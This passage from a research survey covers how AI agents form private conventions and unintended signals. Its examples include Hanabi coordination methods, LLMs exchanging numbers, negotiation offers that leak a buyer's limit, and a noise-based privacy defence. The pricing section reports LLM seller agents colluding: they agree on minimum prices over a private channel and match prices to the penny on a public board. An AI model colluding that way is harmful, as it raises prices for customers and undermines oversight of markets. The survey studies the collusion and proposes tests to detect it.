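
These failures mean that whether a signal is intended can depend on who receives it. A hint in an established code passes the test for an intended signal, since Alice would have no reason to give it if Bob were certain to play the card anyway. But only a partner who trained with her will draw the conclusion she intends. A stranger may draw a different conclusion from the same hint, and for that stranger it is an unintended signal.

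### Decoding actions and hiding the noise

The first successful methods for Hanabi were meant to help agents form such codes. To read an action, a partner has to know what the agent would have done if it had seen other cards. The Bayesian Action Decoder of Foerster and colleagues makes this knowledge public. Before each move, all the agents compute the same plan, which lists an action for every set of cards the acting player might be looking at. Once that player has acted, everyone rules out the sets for which the plan gives a different action:

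P(cards | action) ∝ P(cards) if the plan assigns that action to those cards, and 0 otherwise

Every agent can calculate this public belief from information they all share, so none of them has to work out what the others think it thinks. The agents also experiment with whole plans instead of single moves. They share a random seed, so they all know which plan they are trying and can still decode the action.

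The method averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi, or 23.92 when a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Foerster and colleagues report that the decoded beliefs left about 40% less uncertainty about the cards than hints and card counts alone, and conclude that roughly 40% of the information was conveyed by convention. The two percentages needn't match exactly, because the share conveyed by convention also depends on how much the hints had already revealed. Either way, anyone who knew only the rules would have missed a good part of what the agents told each other.

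Some of the code was simple enough to work out from the games. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the teammate's newest card was playable, and the teammate played that card next in over 80% of cases. The agent also sometimes gave up a life to tell its teammate something by trying to play a card that didn't fit, which a human partner would naturally take for a blunder.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with a conflict between learning and being understood. Random exploration, which an agent needs in order to learn, makes its deliberate actions harder to read. If the agent explores with probability ε and has n actions to choose from, an observer's belief about the hidden situation becomes

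P(situation | action) ∝ P(situation) × [(1 − ε) × m + ε/n]

where m is 1 if the action is the one the agent considers best in that situation, and 0 if it isn't. The ε/n term is the same for every situation, so it blurs the message.

Random exploration obscures rare signals the most. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, so an agent with ε at 10% picks each one at random in 0.5% of its moves. If it also uses one of those actions deliberately in one situation out of 200, those deliberate uses make up only 0.45% of its moves. A partner who sees the action should therefore think it slightly more likely to be random than a message, and a useful convention may never form.

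Hu and Foerster's solution was to give the agents extra information during training. When an agent takes an exploratory action in the game, its teammates also receive the action it considers best. Exploration stops once training ends, so the agent always takes the action it considers best and its teammates no longer need the extra input. In a small test game with a top score of 10, this raised the average score from about 9.5 to 9.97. In two-player Hanabi, the best agent trained this way reached 24.08.

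The method produced good teams, but each team still had its own private code. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, twelve such agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

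### Removing interchangeable labels

Other-Play, the method that paper introduced, targets conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. Suppose you and a stranger must each pick one of ten levers without communicating, and you score only if you pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with themselves, but two agents from separate runs usually settle on different ones. If both players choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

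Other-Play gets an agent to find that lever by training it with a partner for whom the interchangeable labels have been shuffled:

choose π to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Here J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the joint policy π, and φ swaps labels in a way that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. A card that is green to Alice is often a different colour to Bob, so the two can no longer learn to use a "green" hint to mean "play your newest card".

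Other-Play raised the cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed its self-play score. The best version, which also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, reached 22.07 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with this agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons, an encouraging result for a small test.

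A convention survives the shuffling if it doesn't depend on which label an agent uses. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rank hints can still acquire arbitrary meanings, because ranks aren't interchangeable (a 1 must be played before a 2). Other-Play also needs someone to specify the symmetries in advance. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that it isn't optimal even for the problem it was meant to solve, because several incompatible policies can be equally good by its standard and it has no consistent way to choose between them.

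### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning attacks the mechanism that produced the code in the first place, in which Bob learns to draw conclusions from Alice's habits. It starts from a fixed base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁. Agents interpret all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but expect everyone to follow π₁ from now on. The value of a position is

V[π₀→π₁](h) = Σ P(w | h, π₀) × V[π₁](w)

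where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and w is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The first factor is the probability of that history given h, if everybody had played π₀ until now. The second is the expected future score if everybody plays π₁ from that point. The sum runs over all histories that fit what the agent has seen. The agent then favours actions with high values:

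π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q[π₀→π₁](a | h) / T)

Q is the value of taking action a first, and T is a temperature. When T is low, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

π₀ is usually a policy that acts at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden history depends on how likely it was to begin with, how well it fits the observations, and how likely the players' actions were under it. A random player takes each action with the same probability whatever cards it sees, so the last factor is equal for every history and cancels out, leaving only grounded information. If a teammate calls a card green, the player learns that the card is green but infers nothing more from the teammate's decision to mention it. Any base policy that ignores private information has the same effect.

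This also explains why the method has only one solution. In ordinary self-play, what an agent should believe depends on its partner's policy, and the best policy depends on what the partner will believe. Many codes satisfy both conditions. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by fixing the beliefs in advance. At the last move of the game, the beliefs and the rules determine the value of every action, and the formula for π₁ turns these values into exact probabilities. The values at the second-to-last move can then be calculated, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues proved that there is exactly one π₁ for any given π₀ and any T above zero. Two developers working independently would therefore arrive at the same policy if they chose the same π₀ and T and their training worked perfectly.

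The proof requires players to take turns. If two players must pick the same lever at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method is no different from self-play. Developers can get around this by putting the moves in an artificial order and hiding each move from the other player until both have moved, but the order they choose may affect the result.

The toy game with the pet shows how such an agent reasons. Suppose the light is on. Bob interprets this as if Alice had acted at random. She would then have turned it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns nothing about the pet. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so she values turning on the light at 0.5. Ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. She still acts to inform Bob, but only through what he can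 see for himself. An agent that also expected Bob to act randomly in future would end the game, because showing him the pet would waste 5 points.

In Hanabi, nobody can calculate these grounded beliefs exactly, so Hu and colleagues first trained a network to guess a player's own hand as if all earlier moves had been random. During training, the agent then tried each action in an imaginary game with a hand drawn from those guesses, let its partner reply according to the current π₁, and learned from the result. The researchers note that giving an ordinary self-play agent the grounded beliefs as an extra input isn't enough, because the agents would still develop conventions.

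The resulting policy averaged 20.92 points, about three fewer than the best teams with conventions. In over 60% of its plays, the agent knew both the colour and the rank of the card. In about another 28%, it knew only the rank, and Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

Higher levels reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its π₀, so it assumes that past actions came from a player who acts sensibly on grounded information. If a teammate passes up a move that looks good, a level-2 agent infers that the teammate probably knows a reason not to make it. Level 3 interprets actions as if they came from level 2, and so on. Each level should again have a single solution, so separate runs should arrive at the same conventions.

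| Two-player Hanabi, average score | With itself | With separate runs of the same method | With a bot that imitates human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

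Most of the improvement comes with level 2, and further levels don't help with every partner. Paired with an Other-Play agent that used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card, off-belief learning scored 10.83 at level 1, 15.99 at level 2 and 14.46 at level 4. In the toy game, separate runs began to diverge at the higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute the divergence to situations that come up too rarely for the agents to learn them well, and errors at one level carry over to the next.

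### What outsiders still read into the moves

Off-belief learning controls how an agent reads others, but not how others read the agent. A level-1 agent plans as though its partner will also treat every past action as random. It may tell a teammate that a card is a 3 because the fact is useful, without considering that the teammate might take the hint as an instruction to play the card. Such misunderstandings may partly explain the level-1 agent's score of 10.83 points with the Other-Play agent. The level-1 agent also ignored whatever that partner was trying to tell it, and the score doesn't show which problem lowered it more.

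Later tests used partners with real human conventions. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi site whose players follow the H-group conventions, a large set of written agreements about what moves mean. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents played with the two-player stand-ins and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that strictly follows the first level of these conventions.

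| Two-player Hanabi, average score | With separate runs of the same method | With human stand-ins | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play that rewards varied actions | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play network guided by that program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

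The Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so off-belief learning's 5.19 with the bot is a severe failure. The self-play agents in the top row interpreted one another's actions almost perfectly across training runs, yet scored even lower with the bot. Good cross-play within one method therefore doesn't show that other partners can interpret the agents' actions. Off-belief learning did much better with the human stand-ins, possibly because the stand-ins can adjust to a partner who makes unexpected moves. Dizdarević and colleagues designed the stand-ins to take the whole course of the game into account.

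Other recent work has tested and extended the older methods. Agents from separate runs normally share the same code, which could make them more alike than real strangers would be. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this by training Other-Play agents with eleven different versions of the code for Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the code made no real difference. This is reassuring for Other-Play, though one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, varied the training partners instead. They blocked off parts of the environment to create many virtual versions of it, in which agents met a wide range of imperfect partners.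 They report that the trained agents also worked well with people.

The biggest recent advance uses language models that write programs. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a program that would play well with partners from independent sessions. The model could test its program only against itself. One layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, requires partners to settle on a convention while they play. On that layout, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with themselves and −30 with agents from other runs, while Other-Play agents scored 175 and −11. The programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Some of the programs in the study detected when a partner broke an established convention and then tried to set up a new one.

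Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a description of the H-group conventions, which raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25. They then trained a neural network by self-play and rewarded it for matching the program's moves. This combination scored higher with the bot than the bot does with itself. A written description can therefore give an agent's moves meanings its partners already know.

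The models behind these programs learned from much of the same human writing, so the programs are not complete strangers to one another. People who work with strangers likewise rely on a shared sense of what actions usually mean. The models could also recall most of the H-group conventions when asked, which may have helped with the bot even when Chirra and colleagues did not supply the description. But memory can't easily explain all the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked layouts, yet its programs beat all the older methods in cross-play on each of them.

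General ability doesn't prevent private codes by itself. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score a program gets when paired with a copy of itself, the more capable models scored higher, but their programs also lost more points when they were paired with programs from other sessions.

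## How can we tell whether an action is working as a signal?

If a team's score drops because a stranger has replaced one partner, the old partners probably shared a code. The drop doesn't show which actions carried the code, or whether any agent was reading them. Researchers therefore ask separately whether an action carries information about the agent that took it and whether it changes what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls the first positive signalling and the second positive listening. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening, because an agent's actions can reveal information even when the agent has no reason to share it.

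### Two measures

Mutual information is a common measure of positive signalling. Let θ be a fact about the sender, such as its next move, and let a be the action that may give it away:

I(θ; a) = Σ P(θ, a) × log₂ [P(θ, a) / (P(θ) × P(a))]

The sum runs over every combination of θ and a, and the result is in bits. It is zero if P(θ | a) equals P(θ) for every action. In that case, even an observer who knew all the frequencies would learn nothing about θ from watching the agent act.

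Causal influence measures positive listening. The experimenter sets the action instead of leaving it to the sender, keeps everything else the receiver sees (s) the same, and looks at the receiver's reply r:

C = Σ P(a) × P(r | set a, s) × log₂ [P(r | set a, s) / P(r | s)]

Here P(r | s) is the receiver's average behaviour over all the actions the sender might have taken.

Suppose a warehouse robot turns its front wheels before it sets off. It goes left on half its trips and right on the other half, and the wheels point the way it will go 95% of the time. They carry 0.71 bits of information about its next move, out of a possible 1. A second robot at the junction can wait or go. If it waits 70% of the time whichever way the wheels point, the wheels have no causal influence on it. If it waits 90% of the time when they point left and 10% when they point right, the influence is 0.53 bits.

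Neither measure captures beliefs directly. The second robot may understand perfectly what the wheels indicate and still wait 70% of the time for its own reasons. Zero influence therefore shows only that an action did not affect the receiver's behavior, not that the receiver learned nothing.

Without the intervention, the mutual information between one agent's action and the other's reply is not a reliable test of whether the action affects the reply. If two robots obey the same traffic light, their moves can share a full bit of information although neither affects the other. Lowe and colleagues point out the opposite error. Suppose an agent always announces its move truthfully, and the best reply is to copy the move in half the rounds and do the opposite in the rest. The announcement then determines the reply in every round, but the two look unrelated when averaged over all rounds.

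### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues had two agents play simple games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The agents could exchange messages without penalty before acting. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed each round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action, and anyone inspecting them would have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

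The researchers then changed the messages and left the rest of each round alone. In 89% of the games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of those with eight, the change had almost no effect on what the other agent did. They also trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions about as well as they did when messages got through. In the two-action games, the mutual information was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it.

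The messages carried information about the agents' actions because each agent used one neural network with two output layers, one for actions and one for messages. To choose good actions, the network had to learn features that grouped situations by the action they called for, and the message layer used the same features. Messages predicted actions even when the researchers never trained the message layer (0.171). When the agents used separate networks for acting and messaging, the figure fell to 0.028.

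The receivers ignored the messages because both agents could already see the payoffs, and the messages revealed little more about the sender's choice. An outsider who could not see the payoffs might have found the messages useful. A leak that has no effect among the agents can therefore become an unintended signal when someone new starts watching.

### Getting agents to listen

Agents may also fail to communicate when it would help them. A speaker gains nothing from sending meaningful messages if the listener ignores all messages, and the listener is right to ignore them as long as they are meaningless. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested two additional training terms, a signalling term that favours speakers whose messages vary with what they have seen and a listening term that favours listeners whose actions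 vary with the messages. In one task, each agent saw a different handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. None of the 50 runs without either term led to useful communication, compared with 88% of runs with the listening term, 98% with the signalling term and 100% with both.

Eccles and colleagues also tested the listeners in a treasure hunt by replacing the speaker's messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the listener reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone.

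Ordinary movements can also act as signals. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for having a causal influence on what other agents did. Each agent worked out how others would have behaved if it had acted differently, and got a larger reward when the difference was larger. In a game about collecting apples, one such agent moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered about. Its neighbours could then tell from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see. The agent would presumably have walked to the apple without this reward. The reward seems to have made it stand still the rest of the time, which made its walking informative.

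Grupen and colleagues studied agents that could inform one another only through their positions. Teams of pursuers had to catch a faster evader, and the best teams succeeded even when it moved at twice their speed. On a measure based on mutual information between the agents' behaviour, these teams scored up to 0.375 bits per step on average, compared with at most 0.15 for other methods. Since every pursuer also sees the evader, some of that information may come from pursuers reacting to the same evader, like the two robots at the traffic light.

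### The convention gap

To measure what Hanabi players tell each other by convention, researchers have to subtract the grounded information in their hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, do so by calculating how often plays ought to fail:

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The prediction uses only the hints and the visible cards. For example, suppose a player knows that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Excluding the cards in view, eight possible cards remain, and three of them could be played successfully (a red 2 and two blue 4s). The predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If such plays actually fail 20% of the time, the gap is 42.5 percentage points.

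Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. They checked this with over two million simulated plays that met these conditions and got a gap of −0.01 points.

The paper then measured agents trained by off-belief learning. Agents at the first level interpret past actions only literally, and those at higher levels read more into them. The paper compared these agents with 425 games played between people on a public Hanabi site.

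| Players | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Going by the literal content of hints, the higher-level agents make much riskier plays than level 1 agents, yet their plays fail less often. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, looked for the situations that produce this gap between apparent and actual risk. At level 5, three quarters of it comes from cards that an agent plays right after its partner has hinted their colour. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, these plays should fail 41% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time. The agents evidently learned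 to treat a colour hint as meaning "play this".

People do the same, but they also use the finesse, in which a hint about one card gets a player to play another. The agents hardly ever use it. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which someone played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about another card. The predicted failure rate for these plays was 70%, but only 6% failed. They suggest that off-belief learning's fixed base policy may prevent it from expressing such a hint.

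The people in these games had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points (18.52 compared with 24.16), so the gap doesn't measure skill. Casual players would probably have a smaller gap than these people, because the site's community teaches its conventions.

### Blocking a convention

A large gap in some situation does not show how much the players depend on it. To measure that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from making particular kinds of play, so that they had to take their next-best action instead. Blocking any common play disrupts a game, so as a control they also blocked plays at random, equally often and with the same 1,000 decks.

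The kind of play that contributed most to the gap accounted for about one play in eight. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27, so the convention seems to have added only 0.12 points, and that difference could be chance. Blocking each of the top eight kinds separately lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84.

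The agents could lose so little from a single block because they had other ways to use the same information. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. The delay lowered their score by 2.03 points, but the hint still worked. When the researchers banned every play of a card known only by its colour, the agents lost 5.77 points and their gap fell to 3.5. The agents had no chance to adapt to these restrictions, and retraining might reduce the losses.

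Removing a signal doesn't always show whether it matters. If the score hardly changes, the signal may be unimportant, or the agents may have found another way to convey the same thing.

### When a gap is not a convention

A positive gap shows that plays succeeded more often than the literal information predicts, but it does not show that the players share a convention. In the simplest alternative, one player tends to hint playable cards, and the other may succeed by following a fixed rule such as "play whatever card the hint touched". Fukushima and colleagues simulated such a pair with simple programs and got gaps of up to 15.5 points.

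Something similar happens when level 5 plays with level 1 and takes its partner's purely factual colour hints as instructions to play the card, a signal level 1 did not intend to send. Level 5 fails on 13% of these plays, compared with about 1% when it plays with a copy of itself. Together the two agents score 19.33, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. Level 5 still has a positive gap of 14 points on these plays, probably because the cards level 1 chooses to hint about are often playable.

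In the same study by Fukushima and colleagues, people played with different AI partners. The cards they chose to play had about the same predicted failure rate with each partner, 38% to 41%. The actual failure rate was 14% with a partner that chose hints by reasoning about intent, and 34% with one that did not. The difference also appeared when the same people played with both. This is good evidence that the partner's choice of hints carried extra information, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether people understood the hints or just played whatever card had last been hinted.

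A gap near zero is just as hard to interpret. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will have a gap of zero, even if the partner's hints carry a lot of hidden meaning. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When level 1 plays with level 5, level 1's overall gap is 0.1 points, but its gap on cards that no hint has touched is −19.5. Level 5 would probably have hinted at those cards if they were playable, so the missing hints suggested that they weren't, but level 1 has learned not to infer anything from a missing hint.

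People playing with AI partners had a similar problem. When they played a card that no hint had touched, the play failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. They may have missed a warning in their partner's silence or mistaken a hint for a finesse.

### Numbers between language models

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to messages with no agreed meaning. Pairs of agents played four classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and saw ten numbers from each side before choosing a move. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind today's best. In one version, the researchers told the agents that the numbers were a message to the other player but gave them no shared code. In another, they only asked the agents for random numbers. In a third, an ordinary computer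 program supplied the numbers.

The agents that were supposed to communicate mostly repeated a few numbers from the game's payoffs. In one game between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the most common exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s from the selfish one. The reward was 3 for each agent when both cooperated, and 5 for an agent that defected alone.

To test whether agents were listening, Buscemi and colleagues checked whether an agent's choice depended on the number it had received most often, separately for each combination of model, game and personalities. In single-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations when the agents were told to communicate, and in none of 53 when the program supplied the numbers. But they also found a significant link in 23 of 57 combinations when the agents had been asked only for random numbers. Chance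 alone would produce about 3 in each condition.

If the agents responded to those supposedly random numbers, the numbers were unintended signals. But the test measures association, and the second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. The first agent's numbers could have affected both the second agent's numbers and the first agent's later choice, so the two could be associated even if the first agent ignored the second agent's numbers. An experimenter could check by replacing the numbers with ones from another game and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a test of this kind that shuffles messages while holding the receiver's situation fixed.

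Such a test should compare different messages with each other, and also compare a message with no message. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the program supplied random numbers, and 95% of the time otherwise. Seeing meaningless numbers seems to have changed their behaviour, even though the receiver test found no sign that it mattered which numbers they saw.

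The numbers an agent sent also did not reliably predict what it would do. In the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation has the highest reward but is risky, the cooperative GPT-4o agent sent ten 4s and received ten 3s in each of 18 runs. It then cooperated in nine of those runs and defected in the other nine, so an observer who read the 4s as a promise to cooperate would have been wrong half the time.

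### Prices that match to the penny

Prices raise the same problem, because a seller has to post one whether or not it wants to tell its rivals anything. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximise its own profits. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, customers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost.

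When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

The matching prices might have been signals, such as an offer to keep the price up as long as the others did. But copies of the same model often make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name. Agents with the same costs and instructions might also arrive at the same price independently. Or they might have matched the lowest listing because they would sell nothing at a higher price. Their prices would then have influenced one another,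 but only through grounded information, since a cheaper rival takes customers away whatever its reasons for charging less.

Suppose the product costs 10 and every agent charges 14. An experimenter could separate possible explanations for the shared price by changing what the agents see on the board.

| Test | If the agents only think alike | If they react to the price itself | If they read intentions into it |
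|---|---|---|---|
| Show each agent listings from a different session | Prices still match | Matching breaks down | Matching breaks down |
| Lower one listing to 12 | No response | Rivals cut their prices if that pays now | The response depends on what they think the cut means |
| Lower it to 12 and say that a random draw set the price | No response | Same response as before | A different response |

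The last test matters most because a price of 12 has the same effect on this round's sales whether a rival or a random draw chose it, but only a rival's choice can be a threat or the start of a price war. If the agents respond differently, they are inferring something from the choice. But the added sentence could also affect them in other ways, as Ward and colleagues found when they tried to change a single outcome in GPT-4's prompt. The experimenter would therefore want to try several wordings and check that the agents expect the random price to last as long as a chosen one.

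Economists have a related test for collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that collusion depends on how sellers would react to undercutting, which a high price alone can't show. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) switches one agent to a competitive strategy and checks whether the others lower their prices for a while and then return to the old ones. This response would suggest that an unspoken threat had been keeping prices high.

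Even that pattern has other possible causes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) discusses work showing that the pattern can arise without a scheme of reward and punishment, and that prices can stay high because agents that learn together make correlated errors. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design.

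The reasons that language models write down are another kind of evidence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. An agent that expects retaliation is considering how rivals will react to its price, which it wouldn't need to do for prices to align by coincidence. But it may only expect rivals to protect their sales, so its stated reason doesn't show that anyone has read a price as a message.

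Replacing some of the copies with different models could help rule out coincidence, but the result could be hard to interpret. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion becomes harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. If the prices stopped matching, the agents might have lost either a shared way of reasoning or a real understanding between them. If different models with different costs kept matching prices, but stopped when the experimenter scrambled the listings, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The experimenter would still need the random-price test to learn whether the agents were inferring each other's intentions or just reacting to the price.

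## What do a negotiating agent's offers reveal?

A negotiating agent has to make offers to reach a deal, and those offers reveal something about its reservation price, the worst price it would accept. The other side can use this information, since a seller who knows a buyer would pay up to $3,000 has little reason to settle for $2,700.

A negotiating agent's offers can reveal the most its user can pay, even if the agent never states that limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent that negotiates a health insurance premium for Alice, who can pay at most $3,000. A cryptographic proof stops the insurer from learning this limit directly. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. From these three numbers alone, the insurer can estimate where the offers will stop.

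### Reading a limit from three offers

The agent raised its offer by $250 and then by $100, so the second step was 0.4 times the first. If every later step is also 0.4 times the one before, steps of $40, $16, $6.40 and so on are still to come. They add up to

100 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ $67

so the offers are heading for about $3,017, less than 1% above the true limit.

The insurer can be more confident in the lower end of this estimate than in the upper end. An offer of $2,950 shows that the limit is at least $2,950, as long as the agent never offers more than Alice can pay. This is grounded information, which the insurer can use without a theory about the agent's habits. The upper end depends on the steps continuing to shrink at the same rate. The insurer can't test that with three offers, because they give only one ratio between steps and no second ratio to compare it with. If the third offer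 had been $2,975, the ratio would have been 0.5 and the estimate $3,100, so an extra $25 in one offer would have raised the estimate by $83.

The agent may also follow another schedule altogether. Rani's basic policy is

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

where oₜ is the offer in round t, o₁ the starting point, θ the limit and T the last round. The exponent α sets the pace. An agent with α below 1 makes most of its concessions early, and one with α above 1 makes most of them late. Suppose a buyer starts from $2,000 and is offering $2,500 halfway through the available rounds.

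| α the observer assumes | How far the buyer has moved towards its limit | Limit the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | $2,707 |
| 1 | 50% | $3,000 |
| 2 | 25% | $4,000 |

As with the process that stopped twice, the observer's conclusion depends heavily on its model of the agent. But α is much easier to learn than a stranger's motives. A company that negotiates with thousands of copies of the same agent can estimate α from past deals.

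The number of rounds before a deal can also reveal a buyer's limit. Suppose two buyers start at $2,000 and raise their offers in equal steps that would reach their limits in round ten. Both close at $2,300. If the first closes in round 3, it has gone 30% of the way to its limit, which must be $3,000. If the second closes in round 9, its limit is only about $2,333. A seller who kept a record would ask the first buyer for more next time.

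If an agent raises its offers only to get a deal, whatever they reveal about its limit is an unintended signal. A buyer with $4,000 to spend could deliberately make Alice's three offers to look as if it were running out of money. The insurer couldn't tell from the offers alone which buyer it was dealing with.

### Hiding the limit with noise

Rani tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated negotiations, with limits drawn at random between $2,000 and $8,000. Three machine-learning programs learned to guess the limit from records of earlier negotiations. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 of the limit, which is 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time, but the programs were right 82% to 83% of the time.

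That rate is high, but the conditions favoured the programs. They had trained on about 2,000 negotiations by the same policy they were attacking, and the simulated agents followed that policy's formula. The result applies best to an observer who already knows the agent's software well.

Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer. The noise has a standard deviation of

σₜ = σₘₐₓ × (1 − t/T)^β

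so it is largest at the start and fades as the last round approaches, at a speed set by β. If the noise pushes an offer above the agent's limit, a final step pulls it back down to the limit. Rani calls this clipping.

| Attacker | Limits inferred from ordinary offers | Limits inferred from randomised offers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
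| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Neural network that adapts to the noise | not tested | 34.1% |

The noise roughly halved the attackers' success, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching one took 43% longer on average. The buyer's average saving also fell, from 11.0% of its limit to 9.2%. Rani reports this as a slight rise in the agent's utility, from 0.890 to 0.908, but that measure is the final price divided by the agent's limit, so a higher figure means a buyer pays more. If these averages cover only completed deals, and a failed deal counts as no saving, the average saving fell from 10.7% to 8.3%. More noise made the limit harder to infer but raised the price the buyer paid. At the highest setting, the attackers found 26.5% of the limits on average, and the buyer paid 95.4% of its limit.

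### How strong is the privacy guarantee?

Rani also proves a guarantee of a kind called differential privacy. It says that for any two limits θ and θ′ that differ by no more than Δ, and any set of possible offer sequences,

P(offers | θ) ≤ e^ε × P(offers | θ′) + δ

If ε and δ are small, the offers are nearly as likely under one limit as under the other, so an observer learns little about which limit is the true one. Each round t adds Δ/σₜ to ε.

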